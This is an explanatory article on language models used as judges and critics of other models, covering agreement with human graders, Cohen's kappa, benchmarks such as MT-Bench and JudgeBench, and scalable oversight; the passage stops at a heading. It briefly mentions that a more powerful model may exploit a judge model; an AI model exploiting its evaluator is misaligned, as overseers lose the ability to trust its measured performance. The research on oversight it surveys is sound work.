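# How language-model judges and critics improve as models grow more capable

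## What model judges and critics do, and what makes one stronger

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written prompt. Developers now routinely use these models to evaluate the output of other language models, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". A *judge* here is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. A *critic* is a language model that describes the flaws in an answer in words. The *candidate* is the model whose answers the judge or critic examines. *J1* (2025), a paper on training judges, describes how developers use judges throughout a model's development. Judges provide a reward signal during training, verify answers when the finished model is running, and mark answers on benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models.

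### Why models grade models

Cost is the plainest reason to use a model judge instead of human graders. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid human graders $20 to judge 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. They ran six models on MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. Six models make 15 pairs, so getting one human opinion on every pair for every question takes 1,200 comparisons, or about $1,200 and 34 hours of work at that rate. Twenty models make 190 pairs and need 15,200 comparisons, and every new version of a model needs a new round of comparisons.

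People also disagree with one another about grades. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) lists this, along with cost and slowness, as a drawback of human grading, and describes a common compromise in which a model grades every answer and people audit a sample. Older automatic measures help little because they count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and an open-ended request, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, has no reference answer.

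Human graders may also lack expertise, and money does not solve that problem. A grader who cannot read code cannot tell whether a program works. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue that on hard questions, crowd workers short of time may favour an answer because it looks plausible or is simply longer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) address the more general problem of "scalable oversight", which means supplying reliable labels, rewards or critiques to models that may outperform the people supervising them. To study it with existing systems, they propose tasks on which a model already does better than a typical person but worse than a specialist. Non-specialists try to get reliable work out of the model, and specialists check the result only at the end.

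A strong model can give feedback itself, or a critic model can help a human give it, according to *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024). *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that if evaluation is left entirely to a model, that model may have hidden biases or a more powerful model may exploit it.

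### One question, two answers, four jobs

A small mathematics example from Zheng and colleagues illustrates every job a judge or critic does. It asks how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. Answer A correctly says, in a single sentence, that there are 19. Answer B looks more careful but is wrong. It works through two cases, correctly finds that −15 < x < 5, and starts listing the integers from −14 up to 4, but in the last step it concludes that there are 20. The interval contains 14 negative integers, zero and 4 positive ones, which makes 19.

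| Job | What goes in | What a sound model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The question, answer A and answer B | "A is better", usually after a short explanation |
| Scoring | The question, answer B and a rubric | A number, such as 3 out of 10 |
| Critique | The question and answer B | "The interval is right, but it holds 19 integers, not 20" |
| Revision | The question, answer B and the critique | Answer B with its last line corrected to 19 |

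**Choosing.** In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. The judge must briefly explain its reasoning and then give its verdict (A, B or a tie) in a fixed format that a program can read. This list of qualities can mislead the judge on the integer question, where B has more depth and detail and only accuracy favours A. Zheng and colleagues wrote two other prompts for mathematics and reasoning. One has the judge solve the problem before comparing the answers, and the other includes a reference answer. A developer can act on the verdict directly or collect many verdicts as labels for training another model.

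**Scoring.** A rubric is a written statement of what earns which score. Suppose it gives 7 points for the right count and 3 for clear working. A then gets 7 and B gets 3. If the weights were swapped, B would win, even though the judge applied the rubric perfectly both times. *CDRRM* (2026), which proposes a way of generating rubrics, argues that judges need explicit criteria to score consistently. Prompts vary a lot in how much guidance they give. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares prompts that give little more than a task and a scale with prompts that define each value on the scale. Scoring answers one at a time avoids the growing number of pairs to compare, but Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

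In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at the AI company OpenAI to write critiques, using human-written critiques as examples. They distinguish this task from answering two yes-or-no questions: whether an answer contains any flaw, and whether a given critique is valid and helpful. A model might correctly say that an answer is flawed and still be unable to name a flaw. Critiques help people because checking a claimed error is easier than finding it. Someone who would have missed B's miscount can verify in a few seconds that there are 19 integers from −14 to 4. A critique that is as hard to check as the original answer doesn't provide this help.

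**Revision.** Saunders and colleagues distinguish revisions that respond to a critique from those in which the model is given only the question and the old answer. If a critic wrongly gives 20 as the correct value for answer A, a model that follows the critique will replace a right answer with a wrong one. This risk matters most in *intrinsic self-correction*, where a model revises its own answer with no tool, reference answer or other outside signal to catch the mistake.

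### Three meanings of "stronger"

A stronger judge is one with more general capability. Researchers obtain that capability in different ways, so readers can interpret a comparison between judges only if they know which method the researchers used.

**More parameters.** Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of size. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compare judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models at 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This is about as close as public models come to changing size alone, but the step from 14 to 32 billion also changes the training recipe. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the 32-billion model went through its own final stages of training, whereas the versions up to 14 billion learned partly by imitating the largest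 models in the family. Saunders and colleagues had a similar problem with five models trained on different data, so they ordered the models by *loss* instead of parameter count. Loss measures how badly a model predicts human-written examples that it did not train on.

People usually replace a judge because a newer model has come out. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) covers 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. They include OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026), which have the same list price per word of input.

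A user can compare two such models to learn whether switching judges would help on a given task, but not why it would help. Between releases, a developer may change the training data, the training methods, the size of the model and how much it reasons by default, often without publishing the details. Zheng and colleagues also published their questions and thousands of the human votes in 2023, so a later model may have seen both in training. Yang and colleagues, who also follow one developer's successive releases (MiniMax M2 to M2.7), point out that such a sequence is not a controlled experiment, and they make no causal claim about what changed inside the models.

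**More reasoning before the verdict.** Many recent models can write out long reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 can run with or without this thinking mode, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also describes a "thinking budget" that limits how much reasoning the model can do. Other developers offer a "reasoning effort" setting with levels such as low and medium. Comparing two settings of one model is the cleanest of these tests because the model's weights stay the same.

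Some comparisons labelled "reasoning against no reasoning" use two different models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models as legal decision-makers, includes the same model, GPT-5.1, at medium and low effort. It also compares Magistral Small with Mistral Small, which are different models from the same company, so the difference between them may have causes other than reasoning.

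### Three kinds of ground truth

Evaluating a judge requires correct verdicts to compare its own against. The usual measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict as the human label. Cohen's kappa also measures agreement, but corrects for the amount expected by chance. How well either measure reflects the judge's quality depends on where the labels came from.

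*Crowd preference* comes from ordinary users. On Chatbot Arena, a website that Zheng and colleagues built, visitors put any question to two models and vote for the reply they prefer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voters are unpaid and don't have to register. This method collects many opinions on questions people really ask, but a vote shows only which reply someone liked. Many visitors would presumably pick answer B to the integer question, and a judge scored against their votes would be marked wrong for correctly choosing A.

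*Expert judgement* comes from people whom the researchers selected for skill, but the standard varies. The 58 "expert-level" graders of MT-Bench were mostly graduate students, and they judged everything from role-play to coding. Bowman and colleagues use "expert" only for people who have all the knowledge the task demands. These uses differ enough that a claim that a judge "agrees with experts" is hard to interpret without knowing who the experts were.

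An answer key or a program can determine *checkable correctness* without relying on opinion. For the integer question, the correct answer in the key is 19. Tan and colleagues used such checks to build 350 pairs of answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had one strong model, GPT-4o, answer each hard question several times, kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, differences in style reveal little about which is right. Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Some rejected correct answers because of their formatting, so the researchers had a second model re-check every answer and discarded those on which it and the checker disagreed.

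Tan and colleagues also rank these standards for cases where they conflict. An answer should first do what the user asked, then be correct, and only then be judged on style. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, "1+1=2" is true but still worse than "Barcelona", which at least attempts the question. By this ranking, A beats B no matter how well B is laid out. The ranking gives less guidance for a poem or a piece of advice, where there is nothing to check and preference may be the only standard.

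Benchmarks mix these sources. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tests panels of judges against human votes on Chatbot Arena, expert labels on LLMBar, and the answer key to MMLU's exam questions. A judge that does well on one may not do well on the others.

### Better judges, better candidates

The models that produce answers improve along with the models that grade them, often because they are the same models. The central question is therefore whether the graders get better at finding mistakes as fast as the mistakes get harder to find.

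In a hypothetical example, an old judge catches 60 of 100 wrong answers by an old candidate, and a new judge catches 80 of the same 100. This is an *absolute* improvement. But the new judge has to grade a new candidate, whose errors look more like B's miscount than like nonsense, and it catches only 50 in 100 of those, so supervision has become worse *relative* to the candidates.

Whether that matters depends on the purpose. Suppose the old candidate gave 40 wrong answers per 100 and the old judge passed 16 of them, while the new candidate gives 10 and the new judge passes 5. This is a clear gain for someone who wants mostly correct answers, but it is less reassuring for someone worried about rare, serious errors, because each error is now more likely to pass (5 in 10, up from 16 in 40).

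Common benchmarks measure absolute progress. Norman and colleagues ran judges released in 2026 on MT-Bench, where the answers come from 2023 models, and on the pairs built from GPT-4o's 2024 answers. A high score shows that the judge can catch the mistakes of these older models. To measure relative progress, the answers have to change along with the evaluator. Saunders and colleagues had each model criticise its own answers, so a more capable critic also assessed answers from a more capable writer.

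Even that design keeps the two sides equal in ability, but oversight may also have to work when the supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models this case as a game in which the chance that oversight succeeds depends on the gap in ability between the two players.

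## Agreement between model judges and human experts

If a model judge and a human expert compare the same 200 pairs of answers and pick the same winner in 170, their agreement rate is 85%. That number is hard to interpret alone, because two raters picking at random would also agree on some pairs.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far two raters get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

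κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate the raters would reach if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random.

Suppose the expert and the judge each prefer answer A in 100 of the 200 pairs and answer B in the other 100. By chance, both would pick A in 25% of pairs and both would pick B in another 25%, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

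Now suppose A is the better answer in most pairs, and the expert and the judge each choose it 180 times out of 200. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the same 85% agreement rate gives a kappa of only 0.17. A judge that picked A at random 90% of the time, without reading the answers, would have agreed with the expert almost as often.

Norman and colleagues ran into the extreme version of this problem with RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs in which one answer is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The standard loading program puts the chosen answer first in every pair, so the right verdict is always A. A judge that picks A 90% of the time then has observed and chance agreement of 90% each, so its kappa is zero. Every other judge also gets zero, however good it is. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers before running their judges.

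Raw agreement rates from different datasets are not comparable because they depend on how evenly the labels split. In *GuessArena* (2025), a benchmark built around a guessing game, GPT-4o matched human labels on 92.33% of 1,200 items, while Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 matched on about 88%. These rates can be used to compare the three judges on those items, but judging whether 92% is impressive requires knowing the label split.

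Some researchers report correlation instead, but it can miss a consistent bias in a judge's scores. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores rise and fall with the human scores, so the correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. The paper uses a conventional 1977 scale for kappa, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

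### MT-Bench from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human graders on MT-Bench comparisons about as often as the graders agreed with one another. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human agreed 85% of the time, and two humans agreed 81% of the time. When ties were counted as a third possible verdict, two humans agreed 63% of the time.

Norman and colleagues returned to the same benchmark in March and April 2026 with their 21 judges. They used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, the RewardBench pairs, and the 350 JudgeBench pairs with checkable answers. To measure agreement, they collected one verdict per item from each judge. They also repeated items to see whether verdicts were stable, and swapped the answer order to look for bias. The study produced about 541,000 judgements.

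All judges used the same comparison prompt. The researchers switched off or minimized reasoning for most models that reason before answering, so the results show differences between model sizes and releases but not what extra reasoning would add.

| Judge | Released | Agreement, MT-Bench (no ties) | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.745 |
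| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 0.451 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78.8% | 0.376 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.769 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.616 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 84.3% | 0.440 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 85.1% | 0.484 | 0.871 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.898 |

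On MT-Bench, the 21 judges' kappas range from 0.376 to 0.511. OpenAI's three flagship models, released over 22 months, score almost the same, and Llama 3.3 70B from 2024 scores higher than the newest of them. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newest models in the study, has the lowest score. Neighbouring judges in the full ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average. With 2,391 comparisons, random error could move an agreement rate by about 1.5 points either way, which makes much of the ranking order unreliable.

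The same three OpenAI models improve steadily on RewardBench, from 0.745 to 0.879, and also improve on JudgeBench. So later releases became better judges, at least from this developer, though their MT-Bench scores barely reflect the improvement.

The best agreement rate in 2026, 85.1%, is almost the same as GPT-4's 85% in 2023, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. The 85% excludes ties, so it leaves out the pairs with conflicting verdicts, which probably raised GPT-4's score. For the 2026 figure, Norman and colleagues excluded only the pairs that humans had called ties.

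### Why 85% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues conclude that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and that raw agreement badly overstates how well judges discriminate. But in the first worked example above, 85% agreement gave a kappa of 0.70.

Their explanation, that MT-Bench has three balanced labels (A, B and tie), can't account for a kappa of 0.48 at 85% agreement. Balanced labels put chance agreement at about one in three, and a lower chance rate makes kappa higher. Kappa would then be (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%, which happens only when one label dominates.

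The more likely explanation is that the two numbers come from different sets of comparisons. The agreement rate excludes pairs that humans called ties. The researchers mention no such exclusion for kappa, so it presumably covers all three labels.

A hypothetical example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose humans judge 1,000 pairs, preferring A in 400, preferring B in 400, and calling 200 a tie. A model judge never calls a tie, picks A and B equally often, and matches the human choice in 680 of the 800 pairs that have a winner. Its agreement rate excluding ties is 680/800, or 85%.

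Over all 1,000 pairs, however, the judge agrees with the humans only 68% of the time, because it is wrong on every tie. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47. In this example, correcting for chance lowers the figure from 0.85 to 0.70, and including the ties lowers it further to 0.47, so ties account for more of the gap than chance does.

Two patterns in the published results fit this explanation. RewardBench has no ties, and kappa there is close to the value expected for two balanced labels. GPT-4o's 88.3% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.77, and the reported value is 0.745. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a slightly higher agreement rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro but a clearly lower kappa. That would be odd if both measures covered the same pairs, but it makes sense if Gemini handles ties more like humans do.

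Humans also disagree a lot about ties. If chance agreement is one in three, the 63% agreement between two humans in 2023 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44, in the middle of the range for the 2026 judges. By that rough comparison, a judge with a "moderate" kappa of 0.48 agrees with a human about as well as a second human grader does.

Norman and colleagues are still right to recommend publishing kappa next to the raw agreement rate. A judge that has trouble with ties can still be useful for ranking many models, since its arbitrary choices between equally good answers tend to cancel out. But checking whether a new version is better than the old one requires a judge that can report no difference.

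### Does a larger or newer judge agree more?

Han and colleagues tested 54 judges on a narrower task, deciding whether an answer matches a reference answer. The 1,994 items covered reading comprehension, technical support, company documents and similar material. Three annotators with degrees and relevant expertise scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, after a pilot that required 80% accuracy. The average kappa between two humans was 0.801.

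Larger judges do not always score higher than smaller ones from other model families. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.812, while Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, scored 0.790. Newer judges do not always score higher either. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.723, and GPT-5-chat, from 2025, scored 0.720.

Within a family, though, size often makes a large difference, especially among small models. Gemma 3's score rose from 0.560 at 1 billion parameters to 0.686 at 12 billion and 0.812 at 27 billion. Llama 3.1's rose from 0.730 at 8 billion to 0.798 at 70 billion, then stopped improving. The finding that a judge's size is not decisive therefore applies to choosing between families, and does not imply that a tiny model is good enough.

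The highest-ranked judge, Mixtral 8x22B (0.813), was also one of the four models that wrote the answers. The other three were Llama models or derivatives of them, and several high-ranking judges are Llama models too. The study therefore can't separate good judgement from any advantage these judges had in grading familiar text.

Yang and colleagues looked at the effect of upgrades more directly by running four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax on the same items and testing each step up to the next model. Their pairwise datasets were LLMBar (419 pairs built to mislead a judge), PandaLM (894 pairs from a broad range of tasks) and a sample of 1,997 votes from Chatbot Arena. Testing six upgrade steps on each of the three datasets gave 18 tests.

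Each test uses only the items where one judge was right and the other wrong, and checks whether the newer or larger judge was right on more of them than chance would explain. The researchers used a stricter significance threshold because, with 18 tests, a few would look positive by chance. Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B met that threshold, both on the Arena sample and on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax upgrade changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

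Qwen3 32B reached 67.8% on LLMBar, six points above the 4B model. That gain was spread over two upgrades, and each is hard to detect with 419 pairs, so a non-significant result does not show that an upgrade had no effect. The choice of model family mattered more. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, reached 90.0% on the same pairs.

Results differed on the other datasets. On PandaLM, Qwen3 32B scored 76.9% and the 1.7B model 77.9%, a difference well within random error. On the Arena votes, the best judge reached only 74.2%, compared with 62.5% for the smallest Qwen3. No judge came first on every dataset, so a judge chosen for its score on one may be the wrong choice for another.

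Results are similar on harder professional work, though they come from fewer judges. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 law and finance questions from 182 professionals, with 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer to each question. To choose a judge, they had two experts and three models mark whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of these questions met each criterion.

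The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.605 with the experts, and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, averaged 0.603. Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer small model, scored 0.535. The reasoning model had no advantage over GPT-4.1, perhaps because the criteria already broke the problem into simple yes-or-no questions.

*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to make 20,000 comparisons between papers from a sample of 1,000 submissions to a machine-learning conference. In the resulting ranking, a random accepted paper placed above a random rejected one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

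In a smaller test, which they call a sanity check, Epstein and colleagues compared stronger and weaker judges at finding papers near the acceptance line. GPT-5's selection overlapped with the human one by about 80%, and DeepSeek-V3's by about 50%, which is no better than chance. The test used 20 papers and each judge picked 10 at this setting, so the difference between the models is only about three papers.

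### The human ceiling

When human labels contain mistakes, even a perfect judge will disagree with some of them. These mistakes limit the agreement any judge can reach and also shrink the measured improvements below that limit.

When a question has two options and one correct answer, two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong. If each human is right 90% of the time and raters make mistakes independently, two humans agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Under the same assumptions, a judge with 80% accuracy agrees with a human 74% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy 82%, and a perfect judge 90%. Each 10-point gain in the judge's accuracy therefore raises agreement by only 8 points.

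The same calculation gives a rough ceiling for agreement on MT-Bench. If two humans agree on 81% of pairs without ties, then on these assumptions each is right about 89% of the time, which is also how often a perfect judge would agree with either of them. The best judges already reach 85%. The 89% figure is only an illustration, because real graders don't make independent mistakes and many MT-Bench questions have no correct answer. But it suggests why agreement on MT-Bench could have risen so little over two years of better models.

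Some datasets leave judges more room to improve than others. On PandaLM, Yang and colleagues compared each annotator with the others and estimated a human ceiling of 0.920 in kappa. The best judge reached 0.753, so a better judge could still score higher on that dataset. On 200 technical-support questions from the *Judge's Verdict* data, the humans reached only 0.562 with one another, while the best judge scored 0.620.

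Collecting several human labels for each item and taking the majority raises the agreement that an accurate model judge can reach. If three people are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But if all three tend to make the same mistake, a vote will not remove it.

Judges sometimes agree with humans more than humans agree with each other, as on those technical-support questions. In the study by Han and colleagues, four of the 54 judges did so by a margin the researchers considered notable, although the highest kappa was only 0.012 above the human average. The researchers offer two explanations, but can't tell from their data which is true. The judge may find the correct answer more reliably than any single annotator, or it may follow the most common view and miss distinctions that lead careful people to disagree.

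Whether a model judge outperforms a human expert can also depend on the measure. In the test by Akyürek and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than the second expert on kappa but slightly lower on macro F1 (0.802 against 0.813). Macro F1 gives equal weight to accuracy on met and unmet criteria. With differences this small, it is safer to say that GPT-4.1 was as good as the expert than that it was better.

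A judge can match the human agreement rate while being wrong much more often than the humans. In the earlier example, the humans are right 90% of the time and agree with each other 82% of the time. A judge that makes all of one human's mistakes, and gets another 18 questions in 100 wrong, would also agree with that human 82% of the time, because both are wrong on 10 questions and both are right on 72. But the judge would be right only 72% of the time. Humans and models could plausibly share mistakes like this wherever a polished wrong answer fools both.

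Agreement among several models has the same weakness. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used four frontier models to grade 23 models, including themselves, on written exams for Brazilian judges, with the official marking rubrics. The four rankings were nearly identical, with a concordance of 0.984, where 1 means perfect consensus. Averaging over 74 questions makes such agreement easier to reach, because disagreements about single answers can cancel out.

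Pires and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write answers with access to the rubrics, and the judges gave these an average of 9.96 out of 10, which confirms that they recognise an answer that follows the rubric closely. But no human examiner checked the grades, and the researchers acknowledge that all four judges might reward formal or lengthy writing, or miss the same subtle errors of law.

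## Judging whether an answer is correct

A judge that cannot work out which of two answers is correct can still pick the one that reads better. On matters of preference, this often matches a person's choice, because people also like clear and confident writing. It does not help when only one answer is correct and both are equally well written.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta et al., 2025) compared small Qwen3 judges with thinking mode on and off. Without thinking, the judges did badly on RewardBench's hardest chat comparisons, where the two answers differ only subtly. The researchers attribute this to the judges relying on surface cues, even when the prompt included a rubric or a reference answer.

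### Pairs that differ only in correctness

Those cues are much less useful in JudgeBench, the set of 350 pairs that Tan and colleagues built from GPT-4o's answers, because the same model wrote both answers in each pair. The set has 154 college-level exam questions, 98 reasoning puzzles, 56 competition mathematics problems and 42 programming problems. The researchers reasoned that if a model solves a question only some of the time, it will struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This makes the pairs especially hard for GPT-4o.

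The judge sees each pair of answers twice, in the opposite order the second time. It gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would therefore score 25%. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%. Tan and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but a guessing judge would score about 50% only if it stuck with the same answer after the order was swapped.

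Scores fall when a judge must pick the right answer in both orders of presentation. A 70-billion-parameter judge from *J1* was right on 68.9% of pairs in one order and 72.6% in the other, but on only 60.0% in both orders.

### Why preference data hides the differences

Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on the same pairs but collected one verdict per pair, so chance is 50% and their scores are not comparable with those of Tan and colleagues. Kappa ranged from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, a spread more than four times as wide as on MT-Bench. Ten of the judges show the pattern:

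| Judge | Agreement with answer key, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 65.6% | 0.271 | 0.392 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.283 | 0.465 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.309 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 0.457 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 85.4% | 0.687 | 0.441 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.8% | 0.715 | 0.430 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 0.782 | 0.484 |
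| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.841 | 0.511 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 0.489 |

Kappa on JudgeBench roughly doubles across OpenAI's three flagship releases, which are almost identical on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B drops from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. The order of the top two models depends on the measure, and their agreement rates differ by only about three pairs in 350, so there is little reason to call either better.

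Norman and colleagues conclude that preference labels understate real differences between judges. Noise in the human labels is one cause. Another is probably that judges pick the better-written answer when they can't check the facts. Suppose a weak judge can check the facts in 30 of 100 pairs and a strong judge in 90, and each picks the better-written answer in the rest. If people agree with a factual check 85% of the time and prefer the better-written answer 80% of the time, the weak judge agrees with people on about 82 pairs and the strong judge on about 85.

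When both answers are equally well written, a judge that can't check which one is correct has to guess. Out of 100 such pairs, the weak judge gets 65 right, 30 by checking and 35 by luck, while the strong judge gets 95. These numbers are invented to resemble the real ones, but they show how a judge that can check very little may look almost as good as one that can check nearly everything.

### Solving the problem and judging the answer

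Tan and colleagues tested the expectation that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They had four models answer the JudgeBench questions, then compared those scores with the models' scores as judges.

| Model | Solving, all questions | Judging, all questions | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
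| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

For three of the four models, the overall scores are within about two points of each other. One would expect this if a judge works out its own answer and picks the response that matches it. Such a judge gives the right verdict when its own answer is right, and the wrong one when it makes the same mistake as the wrong response.

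The match is less close within subjects. All four models were better at writing correct programs than at recognising them, possibly because correct programs can look completely different, so a judge can't just compare final answers. In mathematics, the models were better at judging solutions than at producing them. GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the problems but judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors are easier to spot in mathematics.

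This evidence comes from four models on one benchmark, and GPT-4o's solving score partly reflects how the questions were chosen, since the researchers kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. But the evidence fits the results for model size. Within the Llama 3.1 family, judging accuracy rises from 40.9% at 8 billion parameters to 52.3% at 70 billion and 56.9% at 405 billion.

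### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge has less to work out when it can compare the responses with a solution, either its own or one supplied in the prompt.

Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge with two prompts. The simple one asked only for a verdict, while the longer one had the judge write its own answer, analyse both responses and then decide. Accuracy was 50.9% with the simple prompt and 56.6% with the longer one, with the largest gain in mathematics (66.1% to 75.0%) and a small drop in coding. Because the longer prompt also asked for analysis, the improvement may not come entirely from the judge writing its own answer. A judge that can't solve the problem will also write a wrong answer to compare the responses against.

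Jayarao and colleagues gave Qwen3 judges of three sizes reference answers from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They showed the judges every RewardBench pair in both orders, and separately tested the same judges with thinking turned on. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons and on its reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code.

| Judge and task | No help | Reference answer | Thinking mode |
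|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, hard chat | 44.5% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| 1.7 billion, hard chat | 46.6% | 49.6% | 60.1% |
| 4 billion, hard chat | 60.1% | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| 0.6 billion, reasoning | 51.5% | 50.1% | 70.3% |
| 1.7 billion, reasoning | 65.8% | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 77.1% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

A reference solution raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by about 10 points on hard chat and 9 on reasoning, but barely changed the smallest judge's accuracy. Even when given the solution, a judge needs some ability to recognise the same result in different words.

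Jayarao and colleagues point out that this method depends on the quality of the reference. A good reference is easy to get for a small judge, because stronger models can write it. When a judge assesses the most capable model, no stronger model exists to write the reference, so it has to come from an expert, a program or an answer key.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The thinking-mode column compares each model with and without thinking mode. The prompt content was the same, but the sampling settings differed slightly, as Qwen's developers recommend. Thinking mode raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's average score across the four sections of RewardBench by 10.5 points, using 1.8 times the computation. Showing the judge seven worked examples instead raised its score by 4.5 points, using about 8 times the computation.

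Combining several quick verdicts tripled the compute and raised the score by less than one point. This suggests that the quick verdicts repeated the same errors, since combining them would have helped more if the errors had been random.

Reasoning did not help everywhere. On safety questions, a detailed rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it only to 87.7%. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgements depend on following a specific policy, which the rubric spells out. The smallest judge stayed below 50% on safety and hard chat even with reasoning on.

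RewardBench is a fairly easy test, and Tan and colleagues suspect that models have seen some of its mathematics and coding data in training. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini on the harder questions in JudgeBench, and its accuracy rose from 70.6% at low reasoning effort to 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high.

Most of that gain came from reasoning puzzles (69.4% to 89.8%) and coding (35 of 42 pairs correct to all 42). On exam questions, the judge improved only from 63.0% to 67.5%, and medium effort was no better than low. A judge can use reasoning to trace a program or check a chain of deductions, but not to recall a fact the model never learned.

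The results from Norman and colleagues may show a weak form of the same effect. Their settings list no limit on reasoning for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B, unlike most of the reasoning models they tested. These two models rank 5th and 6th on JudgeBench but only 17th and 12th on MT-Bench. GPT-oss 120B also beats GPT-5.4, a newer model from the same developer that ran with reasoning off. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ in other ways too. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875 without its optional thinking mode, so a capable enough judge can do well on these pairs without extended reasoning.

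### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

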